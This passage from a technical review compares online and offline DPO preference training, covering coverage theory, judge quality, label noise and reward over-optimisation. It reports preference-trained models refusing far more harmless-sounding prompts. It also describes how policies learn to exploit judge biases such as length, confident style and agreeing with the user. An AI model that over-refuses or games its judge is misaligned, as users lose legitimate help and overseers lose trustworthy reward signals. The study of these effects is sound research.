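| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 | 80.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
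| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 85.0 |
| Both kinds of pair in every batch | 55.5 | 53.8 | 41.1 | 85.0 |

Online DPO led offline DPO by only 0.6 points on the development average and 1.2 on the held-out average. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO was 11 points ahead, the reverse of Lanchantin and colleagues' result. Offline DPO probably did better there because its pairs contained answers from models far better at chat than the policy. A strong fixed dataset can evidently help more than fresh samples on some measures, but using both worked best.

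The Apertus team nevertheless used online DPO alone for the final 8B model. When they repeated the comparison on four final SFT candidates, online DPO matched the mixture, so they saw no reason to maintain two data streams.

The settings that worked best for the 8B model shortened the average answer of Apertus 1.0 70B from 280 tokens to 160. Its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and its mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ avoided this damage. In Apertus 1.5 70B, the reinforcement learning stage before DPO had already shortened answers from 367 tokens to 253. Online DPO could not easily reverse this, because it only chooses among answers that the model already writes.

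| Training from the 70B RL model | Average | Chat | Instruction following | Answer length | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 88.5 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 88.5 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Both kinds of pair in every batch | 55.6 | 24.4 | 88.6 | 242 | 1.1% |
| Offline DPO | 56.1 | 39.5 | 84.1 | 501 | 10.6% |

Offline DPO doubled both answer length and the chat score, because its chosen answers came from other models. It also weakened instruction following and left a tenth of the outputs degenerate, which online DPO was better at fixing. The team therefore ran offline DPO first to restore the length, then online DPO. The final 70B model averages 495 tokens per answer, with 3.3% degenerate outputs.

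Preference training raised the overall average by 5.5 points for the 8B model and 5.9 for the 70B. However, it also made both models refuse far more often on prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0%, and the 70B model's from 24.7% to 67.6%. The 8B model had only online DPO, so offline answers from other models cannot explain its increase. During online training, the judge scored answers only for helpfulness.

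## Why fresh samples help

Online training may help partly simply because new labels can add information that the policy's own preference pairs lack. Guo and colleagues labelled new answers with PaLM 2-L, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a ready-made reward model. Both judges were trained on data outside those pairs, which may explain part of the 12-to-30-point gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat tests.

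The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain when a developer has only one set of human comparisons, and uses it either for offline DPO or to train a reward model that labels the policy's new answers. No person sees the new answers. Computing on a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it (the data processing inequality), so the newly labelled answers contain no more information about human preferences than the original pairs. Yet training on them often produces a better model.

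### The same data, two different results

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned this puzzle into a theorem. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward. Both routes then fit the same reward to the pairs, so with perfect optimisation they end at the same policy, however many comparisons the dataset contains and whatever answers it covers. (With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the optimal policy.)

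Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same pairs as offline DPO, adding only one linear layer. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the one that the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, and this lead hardly changed with smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass over the original pairs.

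These results are consistent with the data processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information a dataset contains, but a training method may extract only part of it. The rival explanations differ on what offline DPO fails to extract.

### Coverage

A reward estimate is reliable only for answers similar to those in the data. Training makes some answers more common, so an error that hardly mattered at the start can later matter a great deal. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures this risk with the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, assuming the data consist of answers from the reference model. If a policy makes an answer 50 times as likely as the reference model does, a mistake about that answer counts 50 times as much.

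Let $J(\pi)$ be the shared objective computed with the true reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio that any policy could reach on any answer. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, where the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. $C_{\text{near}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$ and can be far smaller.

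The limit of $2R/\beta$ follows from the objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so it has no penalty. A policy that maximises the objective must score at least as well, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in average reward over the reference model, which is at most $2R$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 20.

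DPO has no such limit, because it computes log-ratios only for the stored answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$, and people like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. The best policy is then the reference model. Now suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of both $y_1$ and $y_2$ by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the remaining probability of nearly 0.10 goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence becomes infinite, but the DPO loss does not change, since it depends only on the difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$. This example works with ordinary, inconsistent labels and a tiny error, whereas Xu and colleagues' earlier three-answer example needed a rejected answer whose probability fell to zero.

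Real language models give every answer some probability, so $C_{\text{all}}$ is finite. But it covers policies that always give the same answer, so it equals one divided by the probability of the reference model's least likely answer. For answers of ordinary length, that number is so large that the guarantee is useless. $C_{\text{near}}$ can also be very large, because a small KL divergence does not rule out a huge ratio for a rare answer. Both bounds describe the worst case and cannot predict how many points online training will gain. The advantage of RLHF also depends on keeping the reward model's scores within limits, which developers can do by clipping them, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

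Song and colleagues tested the theory with a method called HyPO. It trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and also samples answers from the current policy, but it uses those samples only to estimate the KL penalty, so no judge labels them. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.4 to 30.7. Fresh samples can therefore help even without labels, which the information puzzle does not cover. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the same summarisation task. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

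A model can sometimes learn about an answer missing from the comparisons by training on similar answers. In another test, Song and colleagues described 100 possible answers by 16 features each and collected comparisons for only 50 of them. The best answer was not among the 50, but DPO and online training both made it more likely, even as the preferred answers in the data became less likely. The comparisons in this test covered every feature. For real language models, nobody can check for such coverage because nobody has a list of the relevant features.

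### How coverage improves from round to round

Song and colleagues treated coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, examined how it changes when a model repeatedly samples new answers. They studied simple policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ lists an answer's features and $\theta$ holds the adjustable parameters. A comparison can reveal the value of a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Coverage is therefore good when the sampled answers vary in the same features as the target policy's answers.

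Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target, with larger values meaning poorer coverage, and let $R$ be the maximum starting distance. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the number of comparisons grows roughly as follows:

$$\text{offline, hardest cases: } \frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy DPO: } C(R)\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons offline but only twice as many on-policy. The offline bound applies to every method that learns from the starting policy's answers, so improving on DPO's loss would not remove it.

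On-policy training helps because each batch improves the policy that generates the next one. The first batch needs about $C(R)$ comparisons to bring the policy closer to the target. A closer policy has better coverage, so a second batch of the same size reduces the error much further. In general, $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, so if the distance falls from 4 to 2, this upper limit drops from about 2,980 to 55. If the first batch is too small, this process does not start.

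Kim and colleagues assume that every new label comes from the true preferences. Their result explains why collecting new human comparisons each round, as Meta did for Llama 3, can be more efficient than collecting them all at the start. It does not explain why labels from a reward model trained on the original pairs should help, unless that reward model is accurate enough on the new answers to replace human labellers. The theory also does not show that data must be on-policy. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that chooses a varied set of answers before training, and it reaches the target in two rounds in the same simplified setting.

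### When the best answers are rare

Coverage should matter most when a model starts far from the behaviour the reward favours. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied this with toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets. On-policy sampling helped most when the highest-reward answers were unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model already gave them a high probability, SFT on good answers could be enough.

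Suppose that about one in 1,000 answers sampled from the reference model is of a certain good kind. If a first round of training makes such answers 7.4 times as likely, fresh samples from the updated model will contain about one in 135. An offline method trains only on the original samples, where the rate is still one in 1,000.

Tajwar and colleagues distinguish two properties of a training method: whether it samples on-policy and whether it lowers the probability of bad answers. SFT only raises the probability of good answers, and it tends to spread probability over everything in the data. PPO and DPO also lower the probability of bad answers, so they can move probability more quickly onto a few good ones. The two properties brought separate benefits, and combining them worked best. This fits the success of online DPO, which has both.

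The pattern also matches the large advantages of PPO and GRPO on competitive and dynamic programming, where the starting models usually failed. The large gains in chat fit it less obviously, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a capable assistant. But the reward model in those runs gave higher scores to longer answers than Llama usually wrote, so the highest-scoring answers may also have been rare at first.

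### Testing the explanations one at a time

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct tests of these explanations. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs, while the online policies learned from their own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs.

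Both online and offline training used IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so neither method could do better merely by moving further from that model. They also tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training. Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, with the clearest leads in summarisation and helpful dialogue.

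To test whether better coverage explained the lead, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The shuffled dataset had the same coverage as the online run, but it brought little improvement except on Chatbot Arena. Since training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, the timing of the data mattered as well as its contents. The policy seems to learn most from a pair when it is still likely to write such answers. Light shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that answers up to 100 updates old can work as well as new ones.

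Data quality did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which both answers in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, which wrote much better answers than the SFT model, but offline training on it barely improved on SFT. Pairing that policy's answers with those of an earlier online checkpoint, which made the two answers more different, did not solve the problem. The offline datasets that worked best contained at least one answer from the SFT model, so closeness to the starting policy mattered more than quality.

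This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that offline DPO's gains came mainly from higher-quality chosen answers. The studies differ in many ways, including model size and the origin of the answers. One possible explanation is that Pan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could already write answers like the better ones in its dataset, whereas a trained online policy had moved too far from Tang and colleagues' much smaller SFT model. Neither study measured this directly.

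The most surprising result is that the online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies but were worse at identifying which of two answers was preferred. A policy can be used as a classifier by comparing the log-ratios of two answers. On the original pairs, offline policies picked the preferred answer 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies did no better than chance. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the answers they wrote.

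A policy can classify a pair correctly even while both answers become less likely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the preferred answers fell in every run, and fell most with offline training. An offline policy can become a better classifier by making answers less likely that it would rarely have written anyway. Online training repeatedly changes the probabilities of answers the policy does write, so it affects generation more directly. The pairs also keep changing, so the policy never trains on one set long enough to become good at classifying it.

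Changing the loss and increasing model size both weakened the evidence against coverage as an explanation for the gap, but neither closed the gap. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better answer in each pair, online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but offline training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the disadvantage of shuffled data also shrank on two of three tasks, while the disadvantage of ordinary offline data shrank more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in large models than the main experiment suggests, although a developer must run online training first to get the shuffled dataset.

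### Why judging may be easier to learn than generating

Tang and colleagues showed that sampling from the current policy matters, but did not show how it helps when every label comes from the old data. Swamy and colleagues propose that the benefit comes from the reward model, because it can learn more from the same pairs than the policy can.

A route through a maze is easier to check than to find. Checking it only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding it requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If writing is also easier to judge than to produce, a reward model can learn to judge answers well from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn to write them well. Reinforcement learning then uses computation instead of human labels to find answers that the reward model scores highly.

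The difficulty for DPO is that its reward model is the policy. Leaving out the reference model and setting $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, the best policy that has already written the text $s$ chooses the next token $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Every token's probability depends on the rewards of all the complete answers that could still follow. DPO's implicit reward is the sum of the token log-ratios, so to get it right the network must account for those rewards at each token. This is harder than scoring only the finished answer, which is all a separate reward model has to do.

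One kind of model can be easier to learn than the other even if both can represent the same functions, as the equivalence theorem assumes. Neural networks often find simple patterns from relatively few examples, even when they could represent much more complicated ones. A reward model trained on limited data will therefore tend towards a simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning searches only for policies that are best under that rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that offline training would give the same result if it could be restricted in the same way, but they know of no practical way to do this without training the reward model first.

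Several experiments support this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than reward models in the form of a policy, and adding DPO's reference model made the predictions worse still. The models ranked in the same order when used to choose the best of many summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries really is fairly simple.

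Swamy and colleagues also tested two other explanations. One is that extra samples make training easier even if they contain no new information, but almost tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate. The other is that reward models benefit more than policies from the wide range of answers in the human data. When the researchers built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own answers, with labels from GPT-4o, an online round starting from the offline DPO model still helped.

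On the narrow dataset, online DPO that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, since it amounted to labelling more SFT answers with an imperfect copy of the judge. It outperformed offline DPO when the samples came from a policy that training had already changed. A separate reward model alone was not enough, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that the current policy's answers matter.

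If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. Online DPO also brought no improvement when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a human-written one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

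The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward model did not have the human summaries and so probably could not predict the scores accurately. Any theory in which online training depends on an accurate judge would predict the same failure. The two-word test avoids this objection, but very short summaries may leave less room for improvement. Both tests used small models on one task.

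### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network cannot represent the function it is supposed to learn. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the networks' limits mattered. In the table, "reward-based training" means fitting a reward model and then finding the best available policy for it.

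| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Reward-based training and DPO both find the best policy |
| yes | no | Reward-based training is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good as reward-based training |
| no | no | Either can win; if both have equivalent limits they tie, and online DPO can beat them |

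In the second row, the policy cannot be perfect. Reward-based training minimises the loss of reward, whereas DPO minimises the error in its predictions about pairs, which may lose more reward. In the third row, even perfect reinforcement learning would optimise the wrong reward, whereas DPO can learn the right policy directly. The argument for a separate reward model therefore fails when that model is the weaker of the two networks.

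It is hard to tell which row describes a given language model. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, as a case where the reward model might be too limited. But in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation tests, small reward models did as well as large ones. The success of online DPO in the last row also needs careful interpretation, because Shi and colleagues' analysis gives it new labels from the true preferences.

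With limited data, a gap can appear even when both networks are good enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which answers have $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the true reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$. A reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, this is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. DPO loses this advantage because expressing the reward through a policy can hide its simple structure. The task is artificial, but it shows that judging can be easier to learn than generating.

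### How much of the gap a separate judge explains

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to get the benefit of a separate judge without sampling new answers. They first trained an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. They then used it to estimate, for each pair, the probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the chosen answer. Standard DPO treats every label as certain and raises the policy's implied preference $p_\theta$ towards 1. The new method, DP3O, replaces that target with

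$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps.

Suppose $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.7$. Training stops pushing the two answers apart when $p_\theta$ reaches 0.7, a margin of 0.85, whereas standard DPO would keep pushing. If $\hat p = 0.3$, the reward model disagrees with the label, and the first update favours the rejected answer instead. The reward model can thus correct some accidental labels by using what it learned from similar pairs, which gives the policy a less noisy version of the data without adding new information.

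The main experiment used 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model based on Mistral-7B generated the labels and later judged the results. A separate judge started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy. For iterative DPO, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and each of three rounds used a third of the prompts. The setting was noise-free only in that the researchers did not deliberately flip any labels. The labels still varied at random, as human choices do, and about 30% went against the larger model's preference.

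The win rates below average two comparisons, one with the SFT model's answers and one with the chosen answers in the dataset.

| Training | Source of preference signal | Average win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | original labels | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| Offline DP3O | separate judge's probabilities | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | the policy's implicit reward | 66.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO | separate judge's choices | 72.7 | 2.67 |
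| Iterative DP3O | separate judge's probabilities | 74.3 | – |

DP3O closed half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO in 42% less time than iterative DPO. Two methods that softened every label by the same amount scored 54.7 and 58.3, below standard DPO, so making the labels less certain does not explain the improvement on its own.

Iterative DPO without a separate judge beat offline DPO by 3.5 points, so new answers helped even when labelled with the policy's own implicit reward. Using the separate judge offline added 4.7 points, which closed half the gap. Combining new answers with the judge's choices added 9.4 points, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. This supports both main explanations. The judge makes the original pairs more useful, and fresh sampling, which even the best offline method lacked, applies the judge to answers that the policy is likely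 to write.

Zhang and colleagues also tested why the separate reward model learns better. They assigned the training labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn. DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. Although the two shared the rest of the network, DPO was more flexible because a policy has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary, while a reward model produces one number per answer. This flexibility lets DPO fit accidents in the data that a reward model does not fit. The result is evidence against the equivalence theorem's main assumption, at least in the form developers use in practice.

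The advantage was smaller in larger models. DP3O raised DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 17.6 with Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 with Llama-3-8B. With Mistral-7B, it performed about as well as iterative DPO in half the time. All these gains depend on a reasonably accurate judge. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO performed much worse than offline DPO.

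## How the quality of the judge limits online training

In online training, the judge labels the current batch of data and also influences the next one. If it overrates an answer, the update makes similar answers more common, so the next batch contains more answers with the same fault.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer also tends to select one that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently across answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer out of eight then scores about 2.0 above average, but its true quality is only about 1.0 above average. Sampling more answers raises the selected answer's true quality and its error equally.

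Systematic bias in a judge is more dangerous than random error. Random mistakes, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, largely cancel out over many pairs, so they mainly slow learning down. A biased judge favours the same feature every time. It may overrate long answers, a confident style or agreement with the user's stated opinion, and the policy can learn to supply these. The bias compounds if the developer also updates the reference model after each round, because the same undeserved bonus then multiplies an answer's odds again.

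Drift is a further source of error, because the policy gradually moves away from the answers that the reward model learned to score.

Random noise in the labels can also turn into bias. In offline DPO, a wrong label affects one pair, but a reward model trained on the same labels may learn an accidental pattern, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase, and apply it to every answer it scores.

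### What happens when labels are flipped

Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 30% or 45% of the preference labels in their dialogue experiment. A flip rate of $\epsilon$ pulls every preference probability $p$ towards one half:

$$p_\epsilon - \tfrac12 = (1-2\epsilon)\,(p - \tfrac12).$$

This experiment treated the larger reward model's preferences as the truth. The labels matched those preferences in roughly 70% of pairs before any were flipped, 58% with 30% flipped and 52% with 45% flipped. When a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows roughly as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. By that measure, the 4,700 training pairs were equivalent to about 750 unflipped pairs with 30% flipped and 47 with 45% flipped.

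The table uses the same average win rate as before, and DP3O is again the offline method that learns from a separate judge's probabilities.

| Training | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Offline DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

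With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but its lead shrank from 9.4 points to 5.3. With 45% flipped, every extra round made the policy worse, and the final model beat its SFT starting point in only 16.8% of comparisons. Offline DPO beat that starting point in 52.1% of comparisons, so offline training had barely changed the model's quality.

A judge that chose at random should also have done little damage, because its mistakes would have cancelled out. The collapse suggests that the reward model's errors were systematic. Iterative DPO amplified them by training on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of eight, where large errors are most likely. It amplified them further by turning each choice into a hard label, so a 52% preference counted as much as a near-certain one.

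Zhang and colleagues blame the hard labels, and DP3O's lead over iterative DPO at both noise levels fits that explanation. But DP3O also used the original answers instead of new ones, which could also explain the lead. Testing iterative DP3O with flipped labels would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports results for that method only without flips.

Most language-model judges are better than the labels in the worst of these tests. He et al. compared ten models' judgements with human preferences on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. The models agreed with people between 61% and 82% of the time when they scored answers separately, and between 51% and 74% when they chose between two answers. The difference was largest for GPT-4 on harmlessness, where agreement was 79.1% when scoring and 55.6% when choosing. The way developers ask for a judgement can therefore determine whether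 the same model is a good judge or a nearly useless one.

### Over-optimisation, online and offline

A policy over-optimises when the judge's score keeps rising but the true quality of its answers levels off or falls. The effect was familiar by 2022, but measuring it carefully would have taken a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for a second, proxy reward model. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

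$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level at about 148.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline DPO also over-optimises, even though no separate reward model scores new answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the curve from the reinforcement learning study fitted them well. With a weak KL penalty, models often performed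 best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest barely did when trained with IPO.

Online training overoptimises by finding new answers that the judge overrates, whereas offline DPO does so because it leaves the probability of new answers almost unconstrained. Length explains part of the problem, since the implicit rewards of the smaller models correlated more strongly with answer length. But win rates still fell after their peak when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty.

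Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs was closely related to its win rate. A developer who trains offline therefore still needs some way to judge new answers, if only to decide when to stop training.

A poor judge is a reason to distrust online training, but the 2024 experiments with PaLM 2 showed that offline training is not necessarily safer.

### Using the judge's confidence

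If a judge is often unsure, one remedy is to give its doubtful labels less influence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the loss for each pair by

$$C = 2\hat p - 1,$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's probability that the answer it chose is better. A pair with $\hat p = 0.55$ gets a weight of 0.1, and one with $\hat p = 0.95$ gets 0.9. Unlike a soft label, the weight does not change where the loss is lowest. It only makes doubtful pairs count for less.

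Afzali and colleagues trained small judges, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. They used the judges to label the rest and trained larger policies on the result. Across all experiments, training on the weighted labels beat training on human labels for the same pairs by an average of 5 points, and beat an earlier method, which used unweighted labels from weak models, by 5.2. The gains over the earlier method were smaller for standard DPO on the largest policies, where the average score rose from 57.9 to 60.3 for a 13-billion-parameter model and from 74.8 to 75.6 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

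The improvement cannot all be attributed to confidence weighting, because the new method also trained a better judge. The earlier method used the small model's implicit reward, which agreed with human labels 54.9% of the time on average, while the new judge produced a separate score that agreed 64.8% of the time. When only the weights changed and the judge stayed fixed, weights that fell to zero for undecided pairs gave an average score of 72.7, compared with 69.4 for weights that never fell below one half. This is evidence that the weighting itself helps, although each result comes from a single run in which another reward model scored the answers.

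All these policies learned from fixed pairs, and online training would be a harder test of weighting. Weighting helps when a judge's confidence reflects its accuracy, but if the judge is confidently wrong about long answers, those answers still get full weight. A policy that keeps sampling can find more answers that the judge confidently gets wrong, especially once it has moved beyond the judge's training data.

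Zhang and colleagues also compared judges in an offline test in which a 7-billion-parameter language model defined the true preferences. A separate reward model predicted these preferences with 82.4% accuracy, a smaller language model trained as a judge with 68.3%, and a prompted one with 52.2%. The reward model's probabilities were also the best calibrated, meaning they most closely matched how often its predictions were right. Policies trained on the three judges' soft labels beat the reference model 77.1%, 74.8% and 70.4% of the time. These win rates differed much less than the judges' accuracies, perhaps because offline training did not let the policies try new responses and find ones that the judge wrongly favoured.

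### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

Confidence weighting does not change the judge. A developer can instead retrain the judge on labels for the policy's latest answers, which addresses drift directly. Meta retrained its reward model this way for Llama 3 but did not measure how much that helped.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how the judge's quality limits online training, using GRPO instead of DPO. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, the judge and the policy began as the same model. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing detailed critiques and giving scores out of 100.

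Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of these gains each cheaper method recovered.

| Judge during training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| The same, with new grading rubrics at intervals | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on fresh critiques, smaller budget | about 80% | 100% |
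| Fine-tuned on fresh critiques, larger budget | 100% | 100% |

Training against the judge that was never updated led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps, and even its modest results relied on the expert to show when to stop training. Rewriting the judge's instructions helped with stories but not with research plans, and nearly all the benefit came from the first revision. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, recovering the full gain with a third of the expert judgements for stories and a tenth for research plans.

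The content of the feedback also mattered. A story judge trained only on the expert's scores, without critiques, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, despite having as much data as the best version. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on the policy's current answers, but agreement soon fell again as the policy changed. Critiques probably helped because they explain why an answer is good, and the judge can apply those reasons to unfamiliar answers.

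Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, so timing also matters. Agreement with the expert was an imperfect guide, since true scores sometimes fell while agreement was still positive.

Online DPO also samples from a changing policy, so it should need an up-to-date judge too. The study did not test online DPO, and it ran each method only once or twice. The expert model that scored the best policies highly was also the one that had corrected their judge. That expert's score was an imperfect measure of quality as well, because training directly on it for longer made the answers collapse into a few repeated forms, and the researchers had to stop the training by hand.

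### Scoring a model with a similar judge

Using similar judges for training and evaluation makes the evaluation partly circular. Suppose training lowers an answer's true quality by 0.2 but adds features that both judges overrate by 0.7. The evaluation score then rises by 0.5. Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if its biases differ from those of the training judge, and two language models may both favour long, confident answers.

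The quality of the judge affects some comparisons of training methods more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment, the same larger reward model defined the preferences and scored the policies. This is a reasonable way to test how well a method learns a known preference, but it cannot show whether people would like the answers. For the large gains from online DPO in chat, a reward model judged answers during training and two versions of GPT-4 judged them during evaluation. These judges are separate, but they may share some biases.

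Human ratings provide an independent check on automatic evaluators. In the PaLM 2 experiments, people preferred online DPO's answers to offline DPO's by a wide margin, so at least that advantage did not depend on an automatic evaluator. But people are inconsistent, and they too can favour answers that are longer or that agree with them. A useful human evaluation needs many comparisons and raters who do not know which method produced which answer.

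Tasks with checkable answers do not need a judge, so the mathematics results in favour of fresh samples do not depend on a judge's quality. Such tasks can also reveal damage that a chat evaluation misses. In Zhang and colleagues' larger offline experiments, DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.4 to 15.1 but lowered its GSM8K score from 28.1 to 21.8. DP3O's mathematics score was higher, at 23.5, but still below the SFT model's.

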